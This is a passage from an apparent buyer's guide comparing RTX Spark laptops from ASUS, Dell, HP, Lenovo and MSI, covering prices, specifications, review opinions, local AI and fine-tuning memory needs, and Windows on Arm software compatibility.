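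ASUS also worked with the makers of two open-source programs, ComfyUI and Hermes Agent. In ComfyUI, users build an image or video workflow by connecting boxes that each represent a step. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, carries out tasks in desktop programs, the command line and the user's files. It can operate MuseTree through an add-on, so users can describe a picture in ordinary language and let the agent choose the settings. Owners of other RTX Spark laptops can presumably install both programs too, and ASUS's main contribution is the connection to MuseTree.

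Some of the bundled extras fit poorly with the promise of AI without recurring charges. ASUS's product page *ProArt P16 (H7607, RTX Spark)* lists three free months of Adobe Creative Cloud and three of Google AI Pro, Google's paid AI plan, with up to 5 TB of online storage. Both cost money after the trial, and Google's AI runs mostly in data centers. ASUS reasonably presents this as the best of local and cloud creation, but the trials add little to the laptop's long-term value.

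ASUS says much less about compatibility. Ballerstatus found the word "Arm" only once in the launch material, in a paragraph about battery life. Creative professionals often depend on old plug-ins and specialized programs that have no Arm version, so they should check that their software works before choosing a memory size.

### Reviews of the P16

The P16's performance impressed reviewers. In *Asus ProArt P16 (2026) review*, published by Expert Reviews on launch day, Bray (2026) judged that it showed RTX Spark at its best. Russell (2026) used one for two weeks for TechRadar. In *I tested the Asus ProArt P16 RTX Spark*, he praised its speed in AI, creative work and games and likened it to an M5 MacBook Pro that can also play games. Quijano (2026), in *First look at the Asus ProArt P16 powered by Nvidia’s RTX Spark*, admired the graphics processor but called the software ecosystem only "promising".

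Windows Central considered the P16 the best RTX Spark laptop it had tested, and particularly liked the keyboard, speakers, cooling and low weight. It tested the $4,399.99 version with 64 GB of memory, 1 TB of storage and the 3K screen. It also praised the laptop's speed, but that may not apply to the $2,799.99 model, which probably has the lower-end chip.

Reviewers agreed less on who should buy one. In Engadget's *ASUS ProArt P16 review*, Hardawar (2026) thought it was really only for "AI fanatics". Evenden (2026), in *Tested* for Creative Bloq, similarly recommended it for running agents. Russell had a wider audience in mind, including people who edit photos or play games, but found the high price hard to justify. Windows Central recommended it for developers, engineers, 3D artists and video editors, and advised most other people not to buy it.

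The expensive versions seem to make sense mainly for AI development, 3D work and demanding video editing, since few other people need 64 or 128 GB of memory for the GPU. A cheaper laptop with an ordinary Nvidia graphics card doesn't have that much, but it can also edit photos and play games, and its Intel or AMD processor runs x86 programs without emulation.

### The P14's power limit

Tom's Guide's *Asus ProArt P14 (RTX Spark) review*, published on November 23, praised the laptop's screen, touchpad, low weight and 12.5-hour battery life. It gave the price as $3,699 (£3,199.99 in Britain), which is $1,100 more than the cheapest P14. The P14 was almost the favorite RTX Spark laptop of the reviewer, England, whose main objection was that ASUS had limited the chip's power to keep the slim laptop cool and extend its battery life, and that this made it slower than larger RTX Spark machines.

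Because the N1X has a wide power range, two laptops with the same number of cores can differ in speed. With less power available, the chip has to lower its clock speed when many cores are busy. Buyers are most likely to notice this in long jobs, such as rendering a 3D scene or exporting a video, and less likely to notice it in short bursts of work. The loss of speed is usually smaller than the cut in power, because chips become less efficient as they approach their top speed. Language models may slow down less than 3D rendering does, since they depend more on memory speed.

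The underside got hot even with the lower limit and three fans. England found the P14 unusable on a lap, partly because of the large open vents underneath, which a bed or sofa could also block. This is a serious drawback in a laptop whose main advantage is portability.

Freeman-Mills (2026) was more positive in T3's *Asus ProArt P14 (RTX Spark) review*, comparing the experience to using a MacBook and objecting mainly to the price. England still recommended the P14 for travel, but advised people who need full performance to choose a larger laptop. ASUS's own P16 is an obvious candidate, though it weighs 290 grams more and its cheapest version cost $200 more at launch.

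## Dell XPS 16 Creator Edition

The XPS 16 Creator Edition is Dell's only laptop in the first RTX Spark group. XPS is Dell's premium consumer line, and this 16-inch model is mainly for people who edit video or work in 3D, and secondarily for AI developers. It had the highest starting price in Windows Central's preorder roundup. Some basic facts, including its weight, are still hard to find.

### Price and configurations

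On October 7, Hunt gave the Dell's US price as $3,799, the highest in a range that started at $2,599 for the Surface Laptop Ultra. The Surface price was for Microsoft's cheapest version, so the Dell price was probably for Dell's cheapest too.

| | XPS 16 Creator Edition |
|---|---|
| Chip | N1X with up to 20 CPU cores and 6,144 CUDA cores |
| Memory | up to 128 GB |
| Storage | up to 4 TB |
| US price | $3,799 (preorder, October 7; configuration unclear) |
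| First US deliveries | October 16 for RTX Spark laptops in general; Dell's own date unclear |

It isn't clear which chip the $3,799 model had, or how much memory and storage. It cost about $100 more than the Surface with 32 GB of memory and about $600 less than the ASUS ProArt P16 with 64 GB, so it most likely had 32 or 48 GB, or possibly 24 GB if Dell charges a lot more than its rivals. It almost certainly didn't have 128 GB, since Microsoft and ASUS charged thousands of dollars more for that much memory. A Dell that can run the largest local models would likely cost well over $3,799.

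The maximum specifications come from *Dell XPS 16 Creator Edition NVIDIA RTX Spark AI Laptop*, a page by the Malaysian shop EMARQUE that summarizes Dell's figures. "Up to" 20 CPU cores allows for a model with the 18-core chip, which could cost much less, as Microsoft's 18-core Surface does. It is uncertain whether Dell has sold one in the US.

Dell's *XPS DA16260 LAPTOP* page listed the ordinary XPS 16 at $1,749.99 in April 2026, less than half the Creator Edition's preorder price. The comparison is rough because the prices are almost six months apart and the memory sizes may differ. GamesRadar+ blames the high prices of RTX Spark laptops partly on a shortage of memory chips, which would particularly affect machines that need so much memory.

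Dell advertised the ordinary XPS 16 to creators too, calling it "the ultimate creator's canvas". Photographers and illustrators who don't need a powerful GPU or local AI may well be better off with that model. Its Intel processor also avoids the compatibility problems of Windows on Arm.

The Creator Edition is harder to justify for games, although Dell includes gamers among its intended buyers. GamesRadar+ puts the average price of a gaming laptop with an RTX 5070 Ti at about $2,600. The Dell cost about $1,200 more, and Nvidia compares even the higher-tier N1X only to the RTX 5070, which is slower than the 5070 Ti.

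### Case, screen and ports

Dell machines the case from aluminum. At 17.8 mm, it is almost exactly as thick as the Surface Laptop Ultra and thicker than the ProArt P16, which measures 16 mm at its thickest point. EMARQUE describes the case as engineered for sustained performance. A thicker case leaves more room for cooling, but how much Dell gained from it is unknown. According to EMARQUE, Dell hasn't published the laptop's weight, battery capacity or charger wattage. These are serious omissions for a machine that Dell promotes for work "on the go".

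The screen is a tandem OLED, which has two light-emitting layers stacked on top of each other. Each layer can run at a lower current than a single layer would need for the same brightness, which saves power and slows the aging of the material. The main specifications are:

- a resolution of 3,200 × 2,000
- a refresh rate that varies between 20 and 120 Hz
- full coverage of the DCI-P3 color range
- a color error (Delta E) below 2
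- peak brightness of up to 1,000 nits

The variable refresh rate should save some power when the picture is still. ASUS and Microsoft both advertise a higher peak brightness than Dell, and ASUS also advertises a smaller color error, but these are all manufacturers' figures. Dell's screen meets VESA's DisplayHDR True Black 600 standard, which requires very dark blacks and bright highlights.

EMARQUE gives the pixel density as 142 pixels per inch, which can't be right for this resolution. The correct figure follows from the number of pixels along the diagonal:

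√(3,200² + 2,000²) ÷ 16 inches ≈ 236 pixels per inch

A 16-inch screen with 1,920 × 1,200 pixels would have about 142 pixels per inch, so the shop probably copied the number from a different screen's specifications. At 236 pixels per inch, the Dell is slightly less sharp than the Surface (262) and clearly less sharp than the 4K version of the ProArt P16 (283). Few people will notice the differences at a normal viewing distance.

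The laptop has three USB4 ports with USB-C connectors, an HDMI 2.1b port, a headphone jack and a full-size SD card slot. EMARQUE doesn't list a USB-A port, which both the Surface and the ASUS laptops have, so owners of older drives and accessories will probably need an adapter. The USB4 ports carry DisplayPort 2.1, a newer version of the standard for connecting monitors, which EMARQUE considers unique among RTX Spark laptops. It could help with monitors that have a very high resolution or refresh rate, but the version number alone doesn't guarantee the highest data rate.

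The card slot is useful for photographers and video editors because many cameras record to full-size SD cards. ASUS also publishes a card standard for the ProArt P16's slot, so EMARQUE is wrong to call Dell's the only slot in the RTX Spark range with one. Dell's standard, "SDXC v7.1", gives little indication of speed, because SDXC refers to a card's capacity and version 7.1 of the SD specification covers both slow and fast connections. ASUS specifies an SD Express reader, which uses the same kind of connection as an internal drive and can transfer nearly 1 GB a second with a suitable card.

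### A laptop for creators first

Dell previewed the laptop at Computex in June with a post aimed mostly at creative professionals. The company promised smoother video playback, faster exports, easier work with complex 3D scenes and more responsive AI tools. The post gave much less space to AI developers. Notebookcheck's *Dell reveals first Nvidia RTX laptop for creators* treated the laptop as a competitor to the Surface Laptop Ultra and Apple's M5 MacBook Pros.

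Dell's most specific promise was smoother playback of 4K video in the 4:2:2 format. This format records brightness for every pixel and color once for every two pixels, compared with once for every four in the more common 4:2:0. The extra color information helps editors adjust colors and replace green screens. But many older GPUs have no hardware for decoding 4:2:2 video, so the CPU has to decode it and playback can stutter. Nvidia added this hardware in its Blackwell generation, so Dell's promise is plausible, but Dell gave no figures and didn't name the computer it was comparing with.

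By the October launch, the emphasis had moved to higher resolutions. Qué!'s *Dell estrena el XPS 16 Creator Edition con NVIDIA RTX Spark* (2026), a Spanish news report from October 19, highlighted 8K editing on the laptop without the cloud. An 8K frame has four times as many pixels as a 4K one, so 8K video is much more demanding to edit. Working without the cloud is less novel, because most editors already keep and edit their footage on their own computers. It matters more for AI features such as generating or altering images, which often run in data centers.

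Dell also called this the first XPS with Nvidia's "full stack AI platform". That is true only in a narrow sense, because Dell sold a 2024 XPS 16 with an Nvidia RTX 4070, which could already run CUDA programs. The big change is in memory. The RTX 4070 had 8 GB of its own, while the GPU in the top Creator Edition can use much of the laptop's 128 GB.

### Fine-tuning and other AI development

Developers can run and fine-tune language models entirely on the laptop, using the same CUDA software as on Nvidia's data center hardware. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a company's support conversations, to make it better at a particular job.

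Fine-tuning can need far more memory than running the same model. In a common method that updates every parameter, the computer stores the parameter itself, the direction in which to change it and several running averages, about 16 bytes in all. For a fairly small model with 8 billion parameters, that comes to:

8 billion × 16 bytes = 128 GB

This would fill the most expensive Dell before counting Windows or the training examples, so full fine-tuning is practical only for smaller models.

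Developers usually get around this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a layer with a 4,096 × 4,096 grid of parameters, or about 16.8 million, LoRA might add two narrow grids, of 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096, and train only those. Together they have about 131,000 parameters, less than 1 percent as many as the original grid. The developer can also store the unchanged parameters in four bits each, so the 8-billion-parameter model needs about 4 GB, plus working space. Even the $3,799 Dell should have enough memory for that. The larger memory sizes help with bigger models or longer examples.

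The Windows tools for this work are still new. EMARQUE dates Nvidia's first developer-preview driver for Windows on Arm to July 2026, three months before the laptops went on sale. Alongside the driver, Nvidia released a preview of CUDA Toolkit 13.4, which lets developers build native Arm programs for RTX Spark. Add-ons compiled for x86 Windows don't automatically work in those programs, so developers may first have to find or build Arm versions of some packages.

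### Software compatibility

Dell's June preview doesn't identify any programs as native or emulated. Microsoft's list of native programs for the Surface, which includes Blender and DaVinci Resolve, should also apply to the Dell because the two laptops have the same chip and operating system. Programs built only for x86 depend on Prism emulation.

Plug-ins are a particular risk for the creative professionals Dell is targeting. An ordinary Arm program can't load an x86 plug-in, even though Prism can run a complete x86 program. A video editor might install the new Arm version of a program and find that an old effects plug-in no longer works. Microsoft's solution is Arm64EC, a format that lets a program combine Arm code with existing 64-bit x86 libraries. Windows runs the Arm code at full speed and emulates only the x86 code. But only the program's developer can adopt the format.

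### No independent tests yet

No outlet appears to have published an independent review of the XPS 16 Creator Edition by early December 2026, so there are no measured results for its speed, noise or screen. Endicott (2026) reported on October 17 in *RTX Spark laptops are being called MacBook Pro killers for AI* that early reviewers had praised the first RTX Spark laptops for their local AI performance and design. The Dell probably shares some of those strengths because it uses the same chip.

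The XPS 16's speed in long jobs is harder to predict because it depends on how much power Dell lets the chip draw. ASUS kept that limit low in the ProArt P14. The XPS 16's larger case has more room for cooling, so Dell may have allowed more power, but confirming that would take a long rendering test.

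## HP OmniBook Ultra 16 and OmniBook X 14

HP announced two RTX Spark laptops. The 16-inch OmniBook Ultra 16 is mainly for AI developers and demanding creative work, and the 14-inch OmniBook X 14 is mainly for people who travel. The Ultra 16 went on sale first. It is heavy, but by early November a discount had made it an unusually cheap way to get the higher-end version of the N1X.

### Sale dates and shops

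HP named both laptops on June 1 and said they would arrive "later this year". On September 4, during the IFA fair, HP (2026) narrowed this to "this fall". It planned to sell the Ultra 16 through HP.com and Best Buy, and the X 14 through HP.com and "other retailers".

Hunt's preorder roundup of October 7 pictured only the Ultra 16. On October 16, launch day, *HP Omnibook Ultra 16 Review* (Killian, 2026) called it HP's first machine with the N1X and linked to Best Buy. The X 14's US price and sale date are still unclear, and "this fall" could mean any time until late December.

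The X 14's name could also confuse buyers, because HP sells a 14-inch OmniBook X with an Intel processor. Engadget's *HP Omnibook X (2026) review* gave the Intel machine 9 out of 10. When reading reviews or comparing prices, buyers can identify the RTX Spark model by its Nvidia N1X.

### Configurations

| | OmniBook Ultra 16 | OmniBook X 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | lower or higher N1X | lower or higher N1X |
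| Memory | 32, 64 or 128 GB | 32, 64 or 128 GB |
| Storage | 1 or 2 TB | 1 or 2 TB |
| OLED touchscreen | 16 inches, 2,880 × 1,800 | 14 inches, 2,880 × 1,800 |
| Thickness at the rear | 15.73 mm | 13.53 mm |
| Weight | 2.22 kg (4.89 lb) | 1.71 kg (3.77 lb) |
| Battery | 99 Wh | 80 Wh |
| Speakers | 4 | 2 |
| Card reader | microSD | none |
| Lowest US list price | $3,199 (October 16) | unclear |

The memory and storage sizes come from Thurrott's *HP Announces Three Nvidia RTX Spark-Powered PCs* (2026), and most of the other specifications from Notebookcheck's *HP’s latest OmniBooks get RTX Spark, 128 GB LPDDR5X RAM* (2026). Neither laptop is available with 24 GB of memory, the amount in Microsoft's and ASUS's cheapest models.

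Notebookcheck counted both OmniBooks among the first laptops announced with the lower N1X. As with ASUS's laptops, the launch models with 64 or 128 GB of memory most likely had the higher N1X, while a 32 GB model could have either. The Ultra 16 that Rubino tested for Windows Central's *HP OmniBook Ultra 16 RTX Spark review* had the higher chip, with 20 CPU cores.

Drive speed may also vary between X 14 models with the same storage capacity, because Lilly (2026), in *HP Has Ridiculously Thin RTX Spark Laptops Coming*, reported that HP would offer both PCIe 4.0 and faster PCIe 5.0 drives. For the Ultra 16, Windows Central's *ASUS's ProArt P16 is the stronger RTX Spark laptop overall* lists PCIe 4.0 in its specification table but elsewhere praises the laptop's "faster PCIe 5.0 storage." The table is probably wrong, since Notebookcheck also lists PCIe 5.0.

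### US prices of the Ultra 16

The Ultra 16 started at $3,199 with 32 GB of memory on October 16, and Killian's test machine cost $6,229. The $3,030 difference is far more than an upgrade to 64 GB would cost at the Surface's rate of about $23 per gigabyte, so Killian's machine almost certainly had 128 GB, and probably the larger drive as well. If so, it cost about $330 more than the 128 GB Surface, which has 1 TB of storage, and about $770 less than the 128 GB ProArt P16, which has 2 TB and a 4K screen.

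The 32 GB model soon became much cheaper. Windows Central gave a sale price of $2,799 on November 5, and five days later listed the laptop at $2,799.99 at Best Buy, about $400 below the launch price. Rubino considered this great value for the 32 GB version, and comparisons with two rivals support that:

- Microsoft charged $3,699.99 at launch for a Surface with the same chip, memory and storage, though with the Pro edition of Windows.
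- ASUS's cheapest ProArt P16 cost $2,799.99 on October 24, but it had 8 GB less memory, half the storage and probably the lower chip.

The discount grew before Cyber Monday. On November 29, Bowden (2026), in *This incredible RTX Spark laptop from HP is already $500 off*, thought the reduction made the laptop easier to recommend to creative professionals. The page also describes it as 19 percent off, which doesn't match the launch price, because $500 is only about 16 percent of $3,199. But subtracting $500 leaves $2,699, and:

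$500 ÷ $2,699 ≈ 18.5%

Someone may have divided by the sale price instead of the original price. In that case, the laptop cost about $100 less than in early November. Or the deal may have been for a different configuration.

### Thin, but not especially light

In June, Nvidia promised RTX Spark laptops as thin as 14 mm and as light as 3 pounds. The X 14 is about half a millimeter thinner than that but weighs 3.77 pounds, roughly a quarter more. Nvidia's figures described the best of the whole range, so the X 14 doesn't contradict them, but it is rather heavy for a laptop that HP sells for its portability.

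ASUS's ProArt P14 comes closer to both figures, at 13.9 mm and about 3.3 pounds. The X 14 is 230 grams heavier than the P14 despite its smaller battery (80 Wh, against up to 90 Wh), and only 60 grams lighter than ASUS's 16-inch ProArt P16.

HP advertises the two OmniBooks as the world's thinnest RTX Spark laptops. In a footnote to the June announcement, HP limited the comparison to 14- and 16-inch consumer laptops with Windows on Arm from major manufacturers, and based it on public information and its own analysis. The claim is plausible for the X 14, which is slightly thinner than the P14, but more doubtful for the Ultra 16. HP gives only the Ultra 16's rear thickness, 15.73 mm, while the ProArt P16 ranges from 12.9 mm to about 16 mm. Rubino, who reviewed both, called the ASUS thinner.

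People are more likely to notice the Ultra 16's weight than a difference of a fraction of a millimeter. It is about a pound heavier than the P16 and 0.4 pounds heavier than the Surface, which reviewers already found heavy.

### Cooling, screen and ports

HP gave the Ultra 16 what it calls a "tower hinge and trunk", its first in a consumer laptop. According to Lilly, the design makes more room for ventilation behind the screen. The laptop also has two thin fans and larger heat pipes, which are sealed tubes that carry heat away from the chip. HP intends the cooling system to keep the laptop fast during long AI jobs and creative work.

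The Ultra 16's cooling seems to work, since Killian found the laptop cool and quiet. But Rubino found the ProArt P16's cooling similarly good and its speed largely the same, so HP's more elaborate design doesn't appear to give the Ultra 16 much advantage. The X 14 also has two fans and two heat pipes, in a thinner case. It is unclear how much power HP lets the X 14's chip draw, but HP may have had to limit it, as ASUS did in the similarly thin P14.

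Both OmniBooks have 120 Hz screens that cover the full DCI-P3 color range. HP claims 500 nits in normal use and up to 1,100 nits for HDR video, less than the 1,600 nits ASUS advertises. The Ultra 16 has the same resolution as the X 14 on a larger screen, so it is less sharp, with about 212 pixels per inch compared with 243. The Surface and the Dell XPS 16 Creator Edition are also sharper than the Ultra 16. Windows Central found the Ultra 16's picture more natural than the P16's, and Rubino ranked the screen among the year's best on any laptop.

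The ports are a weakness for creative work. Each OmniBook has two USB-C ports, two USB-A ports and a headphone jack, but neither has HDMI. The Surface and both ProArt laptops have HDMI, a third USB-C port and a full-size SD card reader. The Ultra 16 has a microSD reader, which is useful for drones and action cameras, but many photographers will need an adapter for their cards. X 14 owners will need one for any memory card. Charging takes up one USB-C port, which leaves one for a monitor or a fast external drive. Both of the Ultra 16's USB-C ports are on the left, so it can't charge from the right.

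### How HP divided the two laptops

HP recommends the Ultra 16 to developers, creators, gamers and entrepreneurs with complex projects, especially people who build AI programs. It suggests the X 14 for people who want one portable laptop for work, creative projects and entertainment.

HP announced the same chips and memory sizes for the Ultra 16 and the X 14, but it mentions 128 GB of memory and larger AI models only in its description of the Ultra 16. A 128 GB X 14 should be able to hold the same models as a 128 GB Ultra 16, though it might run long jobs more slowly. The practical reasons to choose the Ultra 16 are its larger screen and battery, its better speakers and its card reader.

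HP's inclusion of gamers is harder to justify. In Tom's Guide's *I just tested the HP OmniBook Ultra 16*, Polanco judged the laptop relatively underpowered for high-end games but far more powerful than everyday work requires.

### HP's case for local AI

HP was less specific about local AI than ASUS. In September, it promised that agents would automate repetitive work and that the Ultra 16's memory would let developers run larger open models and test changes faster. HP didn't name any program of its own for running models or agents on either OmniBook, and Samuel Chang, who heads its consumer PC business, referred only to "open-source tools".

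The June announcement had more detail about software, but mostly for other computers. HP (2026) promised support for agent frameworks such as Hermes on its developer PCs in general, along with starter kits based on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the owner's computer. It didn't specify whether the OmniBooks would get the kits. Its clearest commitment was for the Z2 Mini G1a, a small AMD workstation that it planned to sell with AI frameworks, models and guides already installed. OmniBook owners may have to do more of this setup themselves.

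HP's privacy argument is also vague. The June announcement advertised "secure local processing", but the security measures it described, such as physically restricting wireless access, were for the ZGX Nano, a separate AI computer for classified and remote sites. EMARQUE's *HP OmniBook Ultra 16 NVIDIA RTX Spark AI Laptop*, a shop page based on HP's description, advertises AI "performance that stays local". This is not a promise that the user's data will stay on the laptop, and HP expects AI to work "on-device or cloud".

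Neither announcement argues that local AI saves money, so buyers have no estimate from HP to compare with ASUS's payback calculation.

HP is planning a compact RTX Spark desktop, the OmniDesk, for agents that run for hours. It is meant to keep working after the user steps away. An OmniBook can do the same if it is left on and plugged in, but closing the lid to take it somewhere would normally interrupt the work.

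### Reviews of the Ultra 16

Reviewers liked the Ultra 16 but were less positive about its price. Killian praised its local AI performance, build quality and screen, but found it underwhelming in web and office programs and hard to justify for anything except AI. Polanco similarly considered it a laptop for professionals and found it capable at AI tasks. Hunt (2026), in *HP's OmniBook Ultra is one of the most impressive Windows laptops*, was more enthusiastic, calling its local AI performance exceptional.

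The AI results depend partly on which version a reviewer tested. Killian's $6,229 machine probably had enough memory to run a model such as GPT-OSS 120B, but Rubino's, with 32 GB, had far too little. Someone who buys the discounted version after reading about the Ultra 16's excellent AI performance will be limited to much smaller models.

Rubino used the laptop for three weeks and had few complaints apart from its weight. Rubino liked the keyboard, large touchpad and small 140-watt charger. Smaller complaints included some unnecessary preinstalled software and the lack of a light sensor, which can adjust the screen to the room's lighting. The touchpad also doesn't support Windows Haptic Signals, small vibrations that confirm certain actions.

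Killian, by contrast, listed the "lightweight chassis" as an advantage, which is hard to reconcile with a weight of 4.89 pounds unless the comparison was with bulky gaming laptops. Killian and Polanco found the battery life mediocre, while Rubino found it surprisingly good.

Windows Central preferred the ProArt P16 at a similar price, but its November 10 comparison favored the HP for anyone who could save a few hundred dollars by choosing it. That seems sensible for a laptop that will mostly stay on a desk, but for someone who carries it every day, the HP's extra pound of weight could easily matter more than the saving.

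## Lenovo Yoga Pro 9n and MSI Prestige N16 Flip AI+

Lenovo has two RTX Spark laptops and MSI has one. Lenovo's 15-inch Yoga Pro 9n is a conventional laptop and quite light for its size. The other two, Lenovo's Yoga 9n 2-in-1 and MSI's Prestige N16 Flip AI+, are 16-inch convertibles. Their screens fold around to the back of the keyboard, so people can draw or write on them as on a tablet.

### Lenovo's two laptops

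US shops sell the Yoga Pro 9n as the Lenovo Pro 9n, so buyers who search for "Yoga" may miss it. Lenovo's convertible keeps the Yoga name.

| | Yoga Pro 9n | Yoga 9n 2-in-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | lower or higher N1X | lower or higher N1X |
| Memory | 32, 64 or 128 GB | up to 64 GB |
| Storage | up to 4 TB in two slots | up to 2 TB in one slot |
| OLED screen | 15.3 inches, 2,560 × 1,600, 165 Hz | 16 inches, 2,880 × 1,800, 120 Hz |
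| Touchscreen | optional | yes |
| Pen works on | touchpad | touchpad and screen |
| Thickness | from 16.7 mm | about 18 mm |
| Weight | 1.65 kg (3.64 lb) | 1.94 kg (4.28 lb) |
| Battery | 92.5 Wh | 99.9 Wh |

Windows Central's *I pitted the Surface Laptop Ultra against the Lenovo Pro 9n*, published on November 6, lists the Yoga Pro 9n's chip and memory options. Lenovo announced most of the other specifications in September, and Thurrott's *IFA 2026* (2026), 9to5Google's *Lenovo’s first RTX Spark laptops can have up to 128GB of RAM* (2026) and TechFinitive's *First look at Lenovo Yoga Pro 9n* (2026) reported them.

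The 2-in-1 supports at most 64 GB of memory, which is too little to run GPT-OSS 120B. Anyone who wants to run a model that large on a Lenovo needs the laptop without a folding screen.

The Yoga Pro 9n is nearly 0.9 pounds lighter than the Surface Laptop Ultra and 120 grams lighter than the ASUS ProArt P16. It even weighs slightly less than HP's OmniBook X 14, which has a smaller screen and battery.

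The main compromise is sharpness:

√(2,560² + 1,600²) ÷ 15.3 inches ≈ 197 pixels per inch

The screen's pixel density is no higher than that of any other first RTX Spark laptop, but none of them has a higher refresh rate. The screen also supports G-Sync, an Nvidia technology that matches the refresh rate to the GPU's output to prevent torn images in games.

Both laptops have two USB4 ports, two USB-A ports, HDMI and a full-size SD card slot. TechFinitive lists the Yoga Pro 9n's card slot as UHS-II, which can transfer up to 312 MB a second, and the Prestige's as UHS-I, which can transfer up to 104 MB a second. Photographers with fast cards will therefore wait longer for transfers on the Prestige.

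### Lenovo's sale dates and US prices

Lenovo gave no price or release date for either laptop on September 3, according to Engadget's *Lenovo unveils two Yoga laptops with NVIDIA's RTX Spark*. Nvidia included Lenovo in the October 16 launch, but it is unclear which Lenovo laptop Americans could buy that day. Hunt's October 7 roundup pictured no Lenovo laptops, but two days later GamesRadar+ listed Lenovo among the RTX Spark preorders for October 16, most of them at Best Buy. So at least one Lenovo model was probably on sale at launch.

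The 2-in-1 was available from Best Buy by October 26, when *Lenovo Yoga 9n 2-in-1 Review* (Barr, 2026) gave prices for two versions. Four large US retailers carried the Yoga Pro 9n in November.

| Laptop | Configuration | US price | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoga 9n 2-in-1 | lower N1X, memory unclear | $3,000 (October 26) | unclear |
| Yoga 9n 2-in-1 | higher N1X, 64 GB, 1 TB | $3,750 (October 26) | Best Buy |
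| Yoga 9n 2-in-1 | 1 TB, chip and memory unclear | $3,099.99 (November 12) | Best Buy |
| Yoga Pro 9n | cheapest version | $2,999.99 (November 6) | Best Buy, Walmart |
| Yoga Pro 9n | cheapest version | $3,199.99 (November 6) | Amazon, Newegg |
| Yoga Pro 9n | 32 GB, 1 TB | $2,829 (November 22) | Best Buy |

The November dates are the dates of the articles that listed the prices. Shop listings in such articles often update automatically, so the prices may be slightly newer.

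The $3,750 version of the 2-in-1 looks like good value at $750 more than the base model. If the base model has 32 GB of memory, the extra memory alone would cost around $730 at Microsoft's rate of about $23 per gigabyte, so Lenovo would be charging almost nothing for the better chip. ASUS's 64 GB ProArt P16, with the same storage capacity and screen resolution, cost $650 more than the Lenovo two days earlier.

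The cheapest Yoga Pro 9n is less of a bargain. It costs $2,829 and probably has the lower N1X, the chip that Tom's Hardware's *Lenovo Pro 9n review* tested. Earlier in November, HP's OmniBook Ultra 16 cost $2,799.99 with the higher chip and the same memory and storage. The Lenovo is 570 grams lighter, though, which could easily justify its price for someone who travels a lot.

Windows Central found that the Yoga Pro 9n starts at a higher price than the Surface but costs less in higher-end configurations. The price of the 128 GB version is unclear, but if the pattern holds, it should be below the $5,899.99 that Microsoft charged at launch.

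### Drawing on the touchpad

Both Lenovo laptops come with a pen that lets the touchpad serve as a small drawing tablet. The artist looks at the screen while drawing below it, as with the separate pen tablets many illustrators use. This takes some practice, and a touchpad is much smaller than most pen tablets.

The Yoga Pro 9n's pen works only on the touchpad, not on the optional touchscreen, which Tom's Hardware counted as a drawback. The 2-in-1's pen works on both, and Barr had never seen another laptop that allowed this. That is a strong reason for anyone who draws regularly to choose the 2-in-1, despite its extra weight and lower memory limit.

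### Lenovo's case for local AI

Lenovo designed the Yoga Pro 9n for developers and visual artists who run complex AI models, render 3D scenes or write software, according to Ubergizmo's *Lenovo announces Yoga Pro 9n Yoga 9n and Yoga tablets* (2026). Thurrott reports that Lenovo also promised the laptops can coordinate several specialized agents and automate creative tasks across programs. Lenovo's claim that they support more complete workflows than other PCs and workstations is too broad, since many workstations run the same CUDA software.

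In *Lenovo just put NVIDIA's Arm superchip in two Yoga laptops*, Amir (2026) thought the memory options might interest professionals more than the new processor. With 128 GB, they can run large AI models on the laptop and keep sensitive data there, but only the most expensive Yoga Pro 9n configuration has that much.

Lenovo also has its own AI assistant, Qira. Telecomlover, a small technology site, describes it as "local-first", meaning it processes requests on the device when the device supports this. Qira encrypts the user's personal knowledge base and stores it locally. When a request needs the cloud, Qira sends only the prompt and the relevant context. Users can choose whether to sync their data between devices.

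This is more specific than HP's privacy argument, but the benefit is limited. The relevant context could well include the confidential document the user is asking about. Qira can also connect to Gmail, Slack and Outlook, which usually keep messages on their providers' servers. It's unclear whether Qira makes any special use of the RTX Spark GPU.

### Reviews of the Lenovo laptops

Windows Central gave the Yoga Pro 9n 4.5 stars, half a star more than the Surface. Hunt, who wrote the comparison after using both for weeks, would choose the Lenovo. Its OLED screen has better contrast and avoids the glow that the Surface's mini-LED screen shows around bright objects. Hunt also preferred the Lenovo's speakers, webcam and lower weight. The Surface has a brighter, sharper screen and one more port.

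Freedman, who reviewed both laptops for Tom's Hardware, was less enthusiastic. Freedman tested the 18-core Yoga Pro 9n and liked its vivid screen, ports and two drive slots, but found it expensive and overloaded with preinstalled software. Freedman's main objection to the Surface, that Windows itself still does little with RTX Spark, also applies to the Lenovo.

Barr tested the 2-in-1 with the higher N1X and 64 GB of memory. It was slower than Barr's Surface, which had the same chip and twice as much memory. This is more likely because Lenovo gives the chip less power or cooling than because of the memory, since the extra makes little difference to most programs. Barr also complained about stuttering in web browsers, a muddy webcam picture and a number pad that makes the keyboard cramped.

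However, Barr would choose the 2-in-1 over any other single device for watching films and videos. Lenovo put its six speakers in the hinge, where they stay uncovered in every position.

For Tom's Guide's *I ditched my MacBook Pro for Lenovo's Yoga 9n 2-in-1*, Bacchus replaced a 16-inch M3 Max MacBook Pro with the convertible for two weeks. Bacchus praised its local AI performance, crediting the CUDA cores, and found everyday work smooth. But creative programs ran more slowly than on high-end MacBooks, and games were disappointing for the price. Bacchus found the laptop hard to recommend over a MacBook Pro. That judgment seems reasonable for someone who mainly edits video, but not for someone who needs CUDA or a screen that folds into a tablet.

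### MSI's three versions

Timm's *RTX-Spark-Preise* lists three versions of MSI's Prestige N16 Flip AI+, all with the higher-end N1X. Buyers therefore don't have to check the number of cores the way they do with Lenovo's cheaper models.

| Memory | Storage | Touchscreen |
|---|---|---|
| 32 GB | 1 TB | OLED, 2,880 × 1,800 |
| 64 GB | 1 TB | OLED, 2,880 × 1,800 |
| 128 GB | 2 TB | tandem OLED, 3,840 × 2,400 |

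In its June announcement, MSI (2026) mentioned only the sharper tandem OLED screen, which is limited to the 128 GB version. The ordinary OLED screen also refreshes at 120 Hz and covers about the same range of colors, so the main loss is resolution, at 212 pixels per inch instead of 283. Timm also gives the tandem screen a peak brightness of 1,600 nits.

The laptop has a 99.9 Wh battery, just under the 100 Wh that airlines generally allow without special approval. It also has four speakers and an SD card reader. MSI calls it thin and light, but the June announcement gives neither its thickness nor its weight, which matter for a laptop meant to be used as a tablet.

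### What the folding design adds

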